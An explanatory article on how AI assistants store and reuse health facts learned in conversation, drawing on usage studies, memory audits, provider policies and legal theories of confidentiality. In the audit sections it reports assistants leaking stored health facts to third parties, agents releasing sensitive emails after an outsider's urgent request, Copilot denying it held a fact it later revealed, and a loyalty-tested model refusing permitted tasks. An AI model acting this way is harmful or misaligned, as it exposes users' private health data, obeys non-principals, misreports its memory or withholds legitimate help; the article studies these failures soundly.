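# AI assistants that learn health facts in conversation, and the duty not to pass them on

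## How does an assistant come to know about a user's health?

An AI assistant is software that talks with a user in ordinary language and can also act for them, for example by sending an email, booking a room or filling in a form. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Each runs on a large language model, a program that continues whatever text it is given in a fitting way. Users mention their health in many of their requests, often as a detail in a request about something else. For example, someone who wants a dinner recipe might mention that they have diabetes, or someone drafting a letter to a landlord might explain that they have just come out of hospital.

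An incidentally learned fact is a health fact that an assistant learns while helping a user with something else. Assistants used to be unable to use such a fact after the conversation ended. Many now have memory, meaning they keep information about a user and can use it in later conversations. These assistants also write on the user's behalf to recipients such as hotels, employers and insurers. Together, the two abilities create a privacy problem, because the assistant has access to a fact from one conversation while writing to a recipient who should not know it.

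Maya, an invented user, has told her assistant over several months that her mother had breast cancer, that a genetic test found she has a BRCA1 variant (an inherited gene change that can greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer), that she takes medication for depression, and that she is ten weeks pregnant. She had a reason each time, such as wanting to understand the test report or find out what helps with nausea. Now she wants the assistant to book a hotel for a work trip, answer her manager about travel dates, and apply for life insurance.

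### How common these conversations are

OpenAI's *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (July 2026) reports that more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT health-related questions. The figure was 230 million in January, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (early 2026) reports that healthcare accounted for more than 5% of all ChatGPT messages worldwide. These are the company's own counts, and a "health-related question" can be a general query about vitamins or an admission of addiction.

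*From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults, conducted in June. About a third (34%) use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. One in five adults uses them to understand lab results, and 18% use them for health information they are uncomfortable talking about. Some of that 18% may be telling an assistant things they have told nobody else.

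The largest count of health information in what people actually type comes from Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*. They collected 179,057 ChatGPT conversations from 1,057 volunteers in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, used a language model to label each one, and found personal health information in 21% of them. The definition was broad. About 40% of the positive cases were mainly a matter of age, sex or occupation given as background to a health or fitness question, and another quarter concerned diet, exercise, sleep and the like. Conversations labelled as being about symptoms or stigmatised conditions (mental illness, reproductive health, HIV, drug use) made up about 5% of the total. The true share is probably a bit higher, because each conversation got only one label, and one that named a hospital as well as a symptom could be counted elsewhere. The volunteers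 were also mostly male and mostly under 35.

Many of these messages are about people who are not in the conversation. In October 2026, US users sent more than 40 million messages a week about healthcare for someone else, according to an OpenAI estimate reported in EconoTimes' *OpenAI brings free ChatGPT workshops to caregivers in five US cities* (2026). Maya's mother never agreed to have her cancer mentioned to an assistant, and she may not know that Maya mentioned it.

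### Saying it, showing it, giving it away

The simplest way is for the user to tell it. PBS (2026) carried an Associated Press story about a Texas woman on weight-loss injections who asks ChatGPT about her symptoms instead of calling her doctor. She said she lets it "know my status, how I'm feeling". The assistant learned all four of Maya's facts this way.

An assistant can also learn about a user's health from a document the user uploads. KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, polled US adults in February and March. Of those who had used AI for health in the past year, 41% had uploaded personal medical information such as test results or doctor's notes, which is 13% of all US adults. A document usually contains more than the user has in mind when uploading it. If Maya had uploaded her clinic's letter to ask about one phrase, the assistant would also have received her date of birth,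 her medication list and whatever the letter recorded about her relatives.

Connecting health data to an assistant gives it ongoing access, unlike a one-time upload. Since July 2026, US users of ChatGPT have been able to link hospital records and Apple Health, which stores fitness and medical data on an iPhone. By default, ChatGPT asks permission before using this data, but users can turn that request off. OpenAI states that ChatGPT does not form memories directly from the connected records but can form them from conversations about health. By that description, a lab result could still end up in memory if the user discusses it with ChatGPT.

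An assistant can also infer a health fact that nobody has stated. Suppose Maya had not told the assistant she was pregnant. She asks which soft cheeses to avoid, then what to do about feeling sick in the mornings, and a week later whether her usual hair dye is safe "at the moment". Together, these questions suggest a pregnancy, though none of them would be enough alone. But Maya might be asking for a sister. An assistant that guesses can therefore attribute a condition to someone who does not have it, and this risk matters because many people ask on behalf of others.

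Most of what an assistant stores about users appears to be what they told it. In *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from 80 ChatGPT users and judged that the user's own words directly supported 84% of them. The other 16% had looser support, which could mean a sound inference, an exaggeration or a mistake. The entries covered every subject, so the study gives no separate figure for health. About half of them recorded something psychological, for instance that the user "has a fear of failure" over career decisions. Such notes are close to health information even though they don't name a diagnosis.

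### How memory carries a fact from one conversation to the next

A language model computes each reply from the text it is given. A chat with Maya on Monday does not change the model, so nothing she said carries over to later conversations unless the software around the model saves it as text and later adds it to the model's input. People call this saved text the assistant's memory.

The software first saves information from the conversation. It may keep the history as it stands, or a model may read the conversation and write short notes about the user. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes ChatGPT as extracting notes turn by turn and Claude as doing so at the end of a session. Designs change quickly, and OpenAI has since introduced a background process, which it calls "dreaming", that builds a picture of the user from many conversations at once.

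Users seldom ask ChatGPT to save these facts. Dash and colleagues searched the messages that triggered memory entries for phrases such as "remember" or "add to memory" and found them in 4% of cases; ChatGPT had saved the other 96% unprompted. Zaman and Hoque ran a similar search in several languages, allowing for some misspellings, and put the unprompted share at 95%. A keyword search can miss requests in unusual wording, but hardly enough of them to change the conclusion. Both data sets predate the "dreaming" system.

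When a new conversation starts, the software has to decide which notes to bring back. Some systems search the store for items that resemble the new request. Many skip the search and bring back everything. Pulipaka and colleagues write this simplest design as

$$p = [M \,\|\, q]$$

where $M$ is the full set of notes about the user, $q$ is the user's new question, the double bar means "followed by", and $p$ is the complete text that the model reads before it answers. In Maya's case $M$ might contain the lines "mother had breast cancer", "carries a BRCA1 variant", "takes an antidepressant" and "ten weeks pregnant", next to "prefers aisle seats". If $q$ is a request for a hotel near the conference centre, the model reads the pregnancy and the aisle seat together, a few words apart, and then composes a message to the hotel.

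That formula doesn't record why Maya mentioned each thing. She brought up the pregnancy to ask about nausea, but the note mentions only the pregnancy. Notes can also misstate how long something lasted. In one of the memory entries that Zaman and Hoque print, with identifying details altered, a question about a passing complaint has become a note that the user "experiences a persistent dry cough". They argue that condensing conversations into notes raises the privacy risk. Their counts support this less clearly, since the model they used for labelling rated 3.6% of conversations and 3.6% of memory entries as high or extreme risk. Their stronger argument is that a detail once buried in months of chat now appears in a short list with the user's age, town and job.

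*PersistBench* tests whether the mere presence of an irrelevant note changes what an assistant writes. Each of its 200 items on this point pairs a set of invented memories (ten on average across the benchmark) with a question from a different part of life. A second model scores from 1 to 5 how far the memories intruded on the answer, and a score of 3 or more counts as a failure. The median failure rate across 18 models was 53%, which shows that models of that generation did not reliably ignore notes that had no bearing on the question. The rate does not measure how often assistants misuse memory in general, because the items were chosen to be hard. Pulipaka and colleagues used a search procedure that kept whichever combinations made models fail, then filtered the items again on models that had played no part in the search. The answers also went back to the user, not to an outsider.

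Users often mention their health in the middle of other conversations, as when somebody planning meals wants the assistant to take an allergy into account. Some would rather keep health separate. Axios' *OpenAI's ChatGPT Health tools spark safety debate* quotes Yana Welinder, head of AI at the software company Amplitude, whose one complaint about her many health chats was that they "lived alongside my very heavy other usage of ChatGPT". OpenAI tried a separate space for health in early 2026, but among the people with access, more than 70% of health-related conversations took place outside it. OpenAI then let users make their connected health information available across all their conversations. A fact told for one purpose is often welcome in another, and an assistant that forgot the allergy would be worse at its job. Reusing a health fact is therefore not wrong in itself, and some way of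 telling good reuse from bad is needed.

### Contextual integrity

Researchers in this field most often use the theory of contextual integrity, which the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum put forward in 2004. It holds that privacy is preserved when information moves according to the norms of the setting in which a person shared it, even if the information doesn't stay secret. For example, people don't object when a doctor passes on medical information by sending a blood sample to a laboratory.

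Under the theory, whether it is acceptable to pass on information depends on five things: who the information is about (the subject), who passes it on (the sender), who receives it (the recipient), the type of information, and the condition under which it is passed on, such as in confidence, with consent or because the law requires it. Changing any one of these can change the judgment.

Suppose Maya tells her doctor, a friend and her employer that she is pregnant. Each time, Maya is both the subject and the sender, and the type of information is the same. Only the recipient and the condition under which she shares it differ, so what the recipient may do next differs too. Most people would probably recognise the norms in the table, and the law adds others.

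| Recipient | Condition on which Maya tells | Passing on that fits | Passing on that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | In confidence, for her care | To the midwife or the laboratory | To her employer |
| Friend | In trust, as personal news | To nobody until Maya announces it | To a colleague they both know |
| Employer | When she chooses, to arrange leave or safe duties | To the staff who arrange the leave | To a client |

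The subject and the sender can also be different people. When Maya mentions her mother's cancer, Maya is the sender and her mother is the subject. The BRCA1 result is about Maya, but because relatives share genes, it is also evidence about the genes of any brother or sister she has.

There are at least two transfers of information to judge, one from Maya to the assistant and one from the assistant to somebody else. Zaman and Hoque argue that storing the information is already a breach, because people describe a symptom on the understanding that it stays within that chat, and a permanent note breaks that condition. One can accept the theory but doubt this application, since many users know that their assistant remembers things and like it. Maya may be glad that a recipe request in May takes account of what she said in April. The disagreement is about what users expect, and expectations of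 such a young technology are still forming. The second transfer is easier to judge, because hotels, managers and insurers are old kinds of recipient with fairly settled norms. Tests of assistants can build on those norms. In *LLMs and Contextual Integrity*, Schneier points to one such test, CIMemories, which gives each invented user more than 100 attributes and sets tasks for which a given attribute is sometimes essential and sometimes out of place.

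The hotel needs only a name, dates and a means of payment to take Maya's booking, so the assistant has no reason to pass on any of her four facts. The life insurer, however, may ask about her health outright on its application form, and she could lose her cover if she answers falsely. Her manager has asked only about dates. If the assistant replies that Maya is pregnant and would rather travel soon, that is a direct leak, a message that states a private fact to a recipient who should not have it. An inferential leak lets the recipient work out the fact without stating it. For example, if the assistant writes "Maya can travel until the summer and will then be away for several months", a manager who has arranged parental leave before will probably guess that she is pregnant.

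## What do assistants keep about health, and can users see or delete it?

Maya's assistant can mention her pregnancy to her manager only if it still has that fact when it writes the message. Whether it does depends on the product she uses and how she has set it up. Several providers changed their settings and their promises during 2026.

### What the settings allow

Most assistants with memory have it on by default. *FORGETMENOT* (Jarin, Le and Markopoulou, 2026) lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Grok and the companion app Replika as examples, and Mistral's assistant as the exception. Providers differ more in how they handle health information.

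When OpenAI announced memory for ChatGPT in February 2024, it said it had taken steps to steer ChatGPT away from "proactively remembering sensitive information, like your health details", according to Axios' *ChatGPT keeps having more memories of you* (2025). OpenAI gave the same assurance in its help page *Your year with ChatGPT*, saying that ChatGPT would save such details only if a user explicitly asked. The current help page, OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, does not include that assurance. There, OpenAI tells users that sensitive information they share can appear in memory, and suggests a temporary chat for anything they want kept out. Maya should therefore assume that ChatGPT may keep any of her four facts. Depending on plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, so an appointment confirmation from her clinic could inform an answer even if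 she never mentioned it in a chat.

Claude's memory is on by default for individual users, but since August 2026 it has left out health, religion, politics and similar subjects unless the user opts in. Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that a notice offers this setting the first time Claude leaves something out for this reason. If the user turns it on, a notice appears each time Claude saves a sensitive item. Turning it off again removes the sensitive items already saved. Claude also now writes its notes during a chat instead of after it ends.

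Opting in can be sensible. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy that Claude can take into account when it suggests recipes. Axios quotes a woman who used ChatGPT to prepare for a trip. A nurse had suggested four vaccinations, and ChatGPT recommended a fifth based on lab results the woman had uploaded earlier. The nurse agreed.

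Anthropic's default leaves two gaps. First, a fact missing from memory is still in the chat where Maya mentioned it. On paid plans Claude can search old chats when a user refers back to them, and that search is also on by default. The second gap is harder to close. A filter for health topics might well let through "avoids unpasteurised cheese" because it looks like a food preference, although many readers would take it as a sign of pregnancy.

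Gemini uses earlier conversations by default, according to Google's *Use past chats to get more personalized responses*. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) sets no separate rule for health facts. Google asks users not to enter confidential information they would not want a human reviewer to see. Gemini deletes a user's activity after 18 months unless the user chooses three months, 36 months or no limit. If a reviewer has read a chat, however, Google keeps that chat for up to three years, even if the user deletes the activity. Google separates chats from the user's account before passing them to outside reviewers. Google says it does not use Gemini chats to show ads.

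Copilot has a page where users can manage and delete memories. Meta's assistant had a long-term memory in early 2026, but Jarin and colleagues left it out of their tests because the feature disappeared during the study.

### Finding and deleting a fact

Suppose Maya wants ChatGPT to forget her BRCA1 result. She can check the memory summary, but OpenAI describes it as a high-level view that may omit details, so the result may still be stored even if it isn't listed there. Selecting "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT bring the result up less but doesn't delete it. To remove it, she has to delete it from the summary and from any saved memories. She also has to delete every chat in which she discussed it, including archived chats, delete any file that contains it, and disconnect any app where it appears. OpenAI says that deletion can take time to spread through the system, and that it may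 keep logs of deleted memories for up to 30 days.

Claude lists what it remembers by topic, and users can read, correct or delete each entry. Deleting a conversation does not delete the memory Claude made from it, though someone who clears an embarrassing chat might reasonably assume it does. ChatGPT's saved memories also remain after the chats they came from are deleted.

These controls mostly let users decide whether an assistant keeps a fact, but users may care more about where it turns up. Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026), in *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, interviewed 12 disabled adults in the United States who use assistants or had cut back on them. Memory spared participants from repeatedly explaining their needs, but it also carried facts about their disabilities into conversations where those facts did not belong. Participants wanted a say over where a fact applies,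 how long it lasts and who can access it. They were less keen on deciding remark by remark, and four of the eight who discussed a switch for doing so declined it. Taheri, who conducted the interviews and uses a wheelchair, had seen an assistant insert a stored fact about her typing speed into unrelated emails. Twelve interviews are too few to show how common this is, but a delete button handles such cases badly, since she may well want the assistant to know how fast she types.

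The closest thing ChatGPT offers to a separate space for health is a project with its own memory, which chats outside the project cannot use. For a few months in 2026, OpenAI and its competitors offered spaces specifically for health.

### The separate health areas

Between January and March 2026, five companies launched products that connect an assistant to a user's medical records and fitness data: ChatGPT Health, Anthropic's Claude for Healthcare, Amazon's Health AI, Microsoft's Copilot Health and Perplexity Health. Christakis's *The health AI agent rush* compared them and reported that all five companies stored health conversations apart from ordinary chats, promised not to train on health data, and offered the products only in the United States. HLTH (2026) reported that records connected through the intermediary HealthEx stay out of Claude's long-term memory, and Neowin's *Claude can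 now read your health data and give you personalized insights* reported the same of health-related conversations.

Christakis, a legal scholar at the University of Grenoble Alpes, accepts that these protections are real but thinks the companies were wrong to tie them to a service for connecting records, because hundreds of millions of people were already discussing their health in ordinary chats. He also points out that a promise not to train "foundation models" leaves room for other uses, such as product analytics. Four of the five companies described only vaguely, or not at all, which of their staff could read the data.

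OpenAI announced its version, a health area within ChatGPT, on 7 January in *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026). According to OpenAI's *What is ChatGPT Health?*, a Health conversation could use context from a user's ordinary chats, but no information from Health could pass into those chats. If Maya had asked about nausea only in Health, ChatGPT could not have drawn on her pregnancy when it wrote to her manager from an ordinary chat.

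That separation ended for new conversations when OpenAI moved health into the main product in July. A memory formed in a conversation about health can now personalise any later chat, unless the user has set up a project that keeps its memories inside it. Earlier Health chats remain in a project of this kind.

OpenAI's promises about training and advertising changed too. The table compares the first version of ChatGPT Health, the July launch post, and the rules in OpenAI's *Health Privacy Notice* (19 November 2026) and current help page, *Health in ChatGPT*. "Synced records" are the medical records and fitness data a user has connected.

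| | First version | July 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training on synced records | No | No | No |
| Training on conversations that use them | No | No, whatever the user's setting | Possible, depending on the user's setting |
| Ad targeting with synced records | No | No | No |
| Ad targeting with conversations that use them | No | No | No promise either way |
| Reach of memories from new health conversations | Health area only | Any chat | Any chat |

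A test result now has less protection in conversation than in a synced medical record. If Maya syncs her clinic's records, OpenAI promises not to train on the BRCA1 result in them. If she then asks ChatGPT what the result means, OpenAI may use that conversation to improve its models unless she has turned off the setting called "Improve the model for everyone". The November documents don't show that OpenAI targets ads using such conversations, but they no longer include the July promise not to. Neither the July nor the November promises cover a user who types health facts into ChatGPT without connecting anything. Maya told ChatGPT everything in ordinary chats, so the ordinary settings apply to all of it.

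In January Sara Geoghegan, a lawyer at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), warned that OpenAI was bound only by its own promises and could change its terms at any time (EPIC, *ChatGPT Health feature draws concern from privacy critics over sensitive medical data*, 2026). The promise about conversations lasted less than four months after the July launch.

The default permission moved in the same direction. In July, ChatGPT asked for permission by default. By late November, the default was "Allow low-risk actions". This option is listed after "Allow read actions", so it appears to let ChatGPT read the records without asking first.

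OpenAI describes one safeguard against sharing health information with outsiders. Before ChatGPT acts through another connected service in a way that could disclose such information, a check is supposed to confirm that the sharing matches what the user asked for, and ChatGPT may ask the user to confirm. OpenAI's example is sending a training plan to a running partner. The company gives no figures for how often the check works, and it is unclear whether the check covers a pregnancy recorded only in ChatGPT's ordinary memory. Disconnecting an account removes the synced data from OpenAI's systems within 30 days, but any that appeared in a conversation stays there until the user deletes the conversation.

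### What ChatGPT had saved about 80 people

While the providers' pages describe how memory should work, Dash and colleagues studied 2,050 memory entries that ChatGPT had saved when OpenAI's policy was still not to remember health details unless asked. The entries came from 80 regular users, each with at least 100 conversations, who obtained their data under the EU's data protection law (the GDPR) and donated it to research. A language model classified 7% of the entries as containing data, most often about health, from the GDPR's special categories, which also include religion and sexual orientation.

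A much larger share of participants, 35%, had health information in memory. That percentage probably refers to the 65 participants who had any entries. In the same analysis, 91% of participants had personal data in memory, which would be impossible if the percentage were of all 80. If so, about 23 people had a health fact saved.

Users probably didn't ask for all of the health entries to be saved. Only 84 entries, on any subject, followed a detectable request, and the reported percentages imply about 90 entries about health. For OpenAI's policy to have held, practically all of the requests would have had to be about health, which is hard to believe. The exact share of health entries is less certain, because when two of the researchers labelled 100 entries by hand, they agreed with each other 88% of the time and with the model only 74% of the time.

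Garimella's *What does ChatGPT remember about you?* found far fewer sensitive entries in another collection of real memories. There were 84 out of roughly 12,000, and they belonged to 46 users. But he was counting "highly sensitive" matters such as a mental-health crisis, addiction or domestic violence, and a note about someone's asthma would presumably not qualify. The two studies are compatible. Health notes make up a small part of what ChatGPT saves, but a sizeable minority of regular users have at least one.

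### The FORGETMENOT audit

Donated data can show what is in a memory list, but not whether the assistant has information that the list leaves out. To test this, Jarin and colleagues invented two people and gave each 83 personal attributes, including a medical condition, a blood type and the date of a doctor's appointment. They chose rare but plausible values so that an assistant would be unlikely to produce one by guessing.

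In June and July 2026 they opened free accounts on ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Claude and Replika and worked these attributes into ordinary tasks, such as drafting an email, without asking the assistant to remember anything. Then they tried to get the facts back in new sessions. They read each product's memory page, asked the assistant what it remembered in general, and asked about each attribute by name. They also set tasks that called for a particular attribute, and pressured the assistant, for instance by claiming urgency. With repeats, this came to about 3,800 sessions.

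In the main storage test, the researchers deleted the chat history but left the saved memory in place. ChatGPT still had 67 of the 83 attributes (81%), including 91% of those about health. Replika had about 59%, Copilot 40%, Gemini 34% and Claude 31%. The average across the five products rose from 49% to 58% when the invented users instead pasted in text containing words that an assistant could mistake for a request to remember.

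The table shows the results after ordinary conversations. The second and third columns give the share of the 83 attributes that were disclosed at least once. The last two give the share of all answers to direct questions that revealed the fact, which is why they are lower. Replika's 26% is calculated from the five-product average.

| Product | Visible on the memory page | Recovered by specific questions | Answers revealing the fact, saved memory kept | Answers revealing the fact, everything deleted |
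|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 39.8% | 71.1% | 35.0% | 26.7% |
| Copilot | 0% | 34.9% | 24.8% | 23.8% |
| Gemini | 0% | 30.1% | 10.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude | 25.3% | 25.3% | 10.1% | 0.6% |
| Replika | 38.6% | 48.2% | about 26% | 13.4% |

On average, specific questions recovered 21 percentage points more of the attributes than the memory page showed. Claude had no gap. Gemini and Copilot showed nothing on their memory pages, yet each could produce about a third of the facts. Jarin and colleagues conclude that the products keep an internal memory that users cannot inspect. The researchers could not inspect it either, so some of the extra facts might instead have come from remnants of the chat history they had just deleted. Either way, checking the memory page would have given most users a false idea of what information the assistant still had.

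Asking the assistant what it remembers is not a reliable check either. Copilot denied having one invented user's date of birth, then gave it in reply to a different prompt. With its full memory available, Replika revealed no health facts when asked for them directly, but revealed them every time a task called for them. Across the products, with only the saved memory left, health facts appeared in 14% of answers to tasks and 10% of answers to direct questions. The difference is small, but it suggests that questioning an assistant can miss health facts it would later include in a letter.

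Deletion worked well for Claude and Gemini and poorly for the others. Jarin and colleagues deleted the chats and saved memories, waited 48 hours and asked again. ChatGPT still revealed deleted facts in more than a quarter of its answers, including an invented user's ulcerative colitis and drug use. Copilot's rate had hardly changed. Replika disclosed mental-health details in about 69% of its answers on that subject. On the accounts that had received the pasted text, Claude still revealed the facts in 5.0% of its answers and Gemini in 7.9%.

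I expect some of this is slow deletion, but 48 hours is too short to tell slow deletion from failed deletion, because OpenAI allows up to 30 days to delete some of its data.

Gemini's results are weak evidence that timing matters. The researchers could not find Gemini's option for deleting memories, so they appear to have cleared its activity history instead in both settings. Gemini revealed facts in 10.3% of answers in one setting and in none in the other.

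Some of the differences between products may also be noise. Copilot's rate after full deletion was 23.8% following ordinary conversations but only 1.9% on the pasted-text accounts, even though it had stored more facts on those accounts, and nothing in the design explains the gap. The test used two invented people per product, so the ranking of the five products is less reliable than the general finding that deletion often left something behind. The use of a language model as the judge is a smaller concern, because it matched human labels on 99% of a sample of 500 answers.

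The audit does not describe what Claude now saves about health, because Anthropic switched Claude's health memory off by default in late August, a few weeks after the data collection ended. The tests also covered only free accounts.

In all these sessions the answers went to the account's own user, and telling Maya her own blood type does not leak it. In one further test, Jarin and colleagues had Gemini email a third party, because it was the only one of the five that would send emails by itself during the experiments. They counted a leak when the email contained an attribute that nobody had mentioned in the current session.

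Gemini leaked the attribute in 31.9% of cases, and 59 of the 83 attributes leaked at least once. The emails disclosed severe anaemia, heavy drinking with blackouts, and an emergency procedure after a miscarriage. Identifiers, which include passport and card numbers, leaked only 10% of the time.

Jarin and colleagues describe the prompts behind these emails as "adversarial or unintentional", and liken them to attacks that hide instructions in harmless-looking content. They used the pasted-text accounts, on which Gemini had already stored more, and they give no separate rate for ordinary requests. The 31.9% therefore doesn't estimate how often Gemini would mention a miscarriage while booking a hotel. It does show that Gemini can email a stranger a health fact from memory without the user repeating it. Google acknowledges this risk in its privacy notice, which warns that Gemini may share data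 with third parties unexpectedly.

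## Why should an assistant keep a health fact to itself?

Most people would object to Gemini emailing an outsider about an invented user's miscarriage, but their reasons might differ, and each reason has its own exceptions. If an assistant is like a doctor, it may sometimes have to warn other people. If it is more like a personal secretary, Maya's wishes decide most cases. If what matters is the setting in which she mentioned a fact, her permission may not be enough when the fact is about her mother.

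### Is an assistant like a doctor?

Doctors keep patients' secrets partly out of respect and partly because patients who expect their doctor to talk will hold things back and get worse care. A doctor who doesn't know about a drug habit, for example, may prescribe something dangerous. Confidentiality also protects other people, since a person too embarrassed to visit a clinic may pass on an infection.

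The practical reason applies wherever people speak more freely to someone they trust and benefit from doing so, whether or not the listener is a clinician. There is some evidence that this is true of assistants. One blind participant interviewed by Taheri and colleagues said they might reveal more if they could control what the assistant kept. The same paper cites a 2026 survey by the American Foundation for the Blind, in which 60% of respondents preferred an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents still preferred the AI if a technology company would receive the images.

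Hundreds of millions of people already ask assistants about their health without any promise of medical confidentiality, so a duty of silence may not be needed to make them talk. But some of them may talk freely because they assume a protection that doesn't exist. *Loyal Agent Evals* (Greenwood, 2026) describes *United States v. Heppner*, a 2026 case in which a criminal defendant had used the consumer version of Claude, on his own initiative, to prepare material for his defence. A federal court held that attorney-client privilege did not protect the material, but left open whether the answer might change if a lawyer had directed the work. Although the case concerned legal advice, it suggests that a conversation with an assistant does not gain a professional's legal protection just because people usually have such conversations with a professional.

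The comparison with doctors is also weak because a doctor learns about Maya's pregnancy to care for her and seldom writes to her manager. Her assistant may learn of it while suggesting recipes and then handle her work email. Medical confidentiality gives the assistant a reason to be discreet, but it offers little help in deciding what to put in a letter written on Maya's behalf, a problem that people who act for others face every day.

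### Is it like a human agent?

Agency law covers people who act for others, such as lawyers and estate agents. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship in which one person, the agent, agrees to act for another, the principal, under the principal's control. The Restatement summarizes US case law, and courts often follow it.

Kolt (2026) explains in *Governing AI Agents* that Section 8.05 of the Restatement bars agents from using a principal's confidential information for their own purposes or a third party's. According to a textbook published by Boise State, the ban extends to information unrelated to the agent's assignment, which would include facts the agent learns by chance. If Maya hired a secretary to book her travel and the secretary saw the clinic's letter on her desk, the secretary could not sell the information or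 use it against her.

Section 8.05 is aimed at agents who exploit a confidence, so it doesn't quite fit an assistant that clumsily mentions a pregnancy to a manager. Two other duties fit better. Agents must act with reasonable care, and they must interpret instructions according to a reasonable understanding of what the principal wants. If Maya asked a sensible secretary to send her manager some dates, the secretary would not take that as permission to mention her pregnancy.

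Kolt, a law professor at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, thinks the duty of loyalty is useful for AI agents because nobody can write instructions for every situation. Maya, for example, cannot list everything her assistant should leave out of every email, but she would not need to if it had a general duty to act in her interest.

The ways to enforce that duty carry over less well to AI assistants. Agency law assumes that people are tempted to put themselves first, so it relies on pay, supervision and penalties to prevent this. Kolt points out that AI agents often fail through lack of competence instead, and that fines and damage to reputation don't deter software. Supervision is also difficult, since an assistant may work faster than anyone can check, and checking every step defeats the purpose of delegating.

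Another problem is that software cannot legally be an agent. A comment in the Restatement describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. Kolt notes that the comment includes the words "at present" and that some scholars disagree with it. If the comment is taken literally, Maya's assistant is much like her email program, so a message revealing her pregnancy would be her own and nobody would have betrayed her.

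In *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, Cheong, Hua and colleagues argue that assistants could not meet an agent's duties even if the law allowed them to try. Maya shares control of her assistant with the company that trained the model and the company that built the product. Outsiders can sometimes take control too, because the model processes a hotel's email the same way it processes Maya's instructions. Cheong and colleagues cite experiments by Shapira and colleagues (2026) in which AI agents handed over 124 emails containing sensitive data, including medical records, after someone other than the owner called the request urgent. A human secretary could fall for the same trick, but could lose their job for it.

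Cheong and colleagues add that an assistant completely loyal to its user would also be dangerous, because it would ignore its provider's safety rules whenever the user wanted it to.

### Should the company owe the duty?

Putting the duty on a company is more practical, because a company can pay damages and change its product. In *Designing Loyalty*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, Genasci Smith, Wu and King (2026) propose that the developers and deployers of AI agents owe users a duty of loyalty. Developers train the underlying model and deployers offer the finished product. When someone uses ChatGPT or Claude directly, one company does both. Genasci Smith, Wu and King doubt that courts would find such a duty in existing agency law, because users do not directly control these companies. They therefore want Congress to create it.

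Under the proposal, companies would have to disclose commercial relationships that could influence an agent, and stop it from steering users towards the company's own products or partners against the users' interests. They could use the data only to carry out the user's instructions, unless the user gave informed consent to something else. They would also need the user's agreement before the agent took certain high-stakes actions. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority delegated by a user, and it would start in regulated fields such as healthcare and finance.

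The rule on data matters most for Maya. It mainly targets companies that use people's data for advertising, training or sale. An email that tells her manager too much should also breach it, since none of her instructions called for the disclosure, but the brief does not discuss that kind of mistake. Limiting the duty to delegated tasks may also leave a gap, because Maya was asking about nausea, not delegating a task, when she mentioned her pregnancy. It is unclear whether the duty would cover that fact when the assistant wrote to her manager.

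Genasci Smith and colleagues separately propose a federal privacy law, which fits her case better. It would restrict agents to the data they need to carry out an instruction and regulate passing data on. They don't expect lawsuits alone to enforce the duty of loyalty, because users rarely see a breach and each one usually does them little harm.

The idea is older than AI agents. In the mid-2010s Jack Balkin, a law professor at Yale, proposed treating companies that hold large amounts of personal data as "information fiduciaries", with duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. Lina Khan and David Pozen replied in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019) that company directors already owe duties to shareholders, and that a business built on targeted advertising makes money in ways that go against its users' interests. They also feared that talk of loyalty would distract from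 stronger remedies, such as breaking up dominant companies. Balkin answered that the law can require companies to respect users' interests even when that reduces profits.

Another difficulty with the original idea, according to Cheong and colleagues, is that a social network serves many users with conflicting interests and rarely carries out a task for any of them. This is less of a problem for assistants, since Maya's assistant books a hotel only for her. The conflict with shareholders remains, especially for providers that sell advertising. Genasci Smith and colleagues respond that companies in healthcare and finance already manage duties to both clients and shareholders.

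That conflict matters more when a provider uses health data itself than when the data leaks to outsiders. OpenAI might earn money by using Maya's pregnancy to choose advertisements, but it gains nothing if ChatGPT tells her manager. Companies should therefore resist a duty not to tell outsiders less than they would resist limits on their own use of the data.

Greenwood reviewed the consumer terms of Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok in April 2026 and found that none expressly included duties of loyalty or confidentiality of this kind. Companies that sell software to law firms often accept a limited role as the firm's confidential agent, because lawyers might otherwise put their clients' privilege at risk by using the product. Greenwood proposes that assistant companies make similar promises by contract and test whether their products comply.

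He tried this with GPT-4o mini, a small and now old OpenAI model. He gave the model a written contract setting out its duties, and another model judged that it passed 33 of 40 consumer scenarios. One kind of failure was refusing tasks the contract allowed. We can't conclude much about current assistants from this result, but it shows that a model told to be loyal can become too cautious to be useful.

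### What do people find acceptable?

Contextual integrity is the idea that information should be shared only in ways that fit the norms of the setting where it was disclosed. It gives an assistant a reason to keep a health fact to itself, whatever the assistant's professional or legal status. If Maya tells an assistant she is pregnant to get advice about nausea, the usual norms of such a conversation imply that her manager should not be told. A weakness of this argument is that people may disagree about the norms, particularly for conversations with an assistant.

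Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured some of this disagreement in *It's My Agent, Not Me*. They showed 169 US adults ten scenarios each, drawn from a pool of 60, in which somebody passes on private information. In one, a person tells a friend how another friend is coping after violence from a partner. Each participant judged all ten from the same position, as the sender, the subject or the recipient. The researchers told about half of the participants that the sender's AI assistant would send the message automatically.

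For each scenario, participants accepted or rejected nine versions of the message, which combined three levels of detail with three levels of identification. The vaguest version about the friend mentioned only a healthier routine and didn't name her. The most explicit named her, the park where she jogs and the support organisation she had visited.

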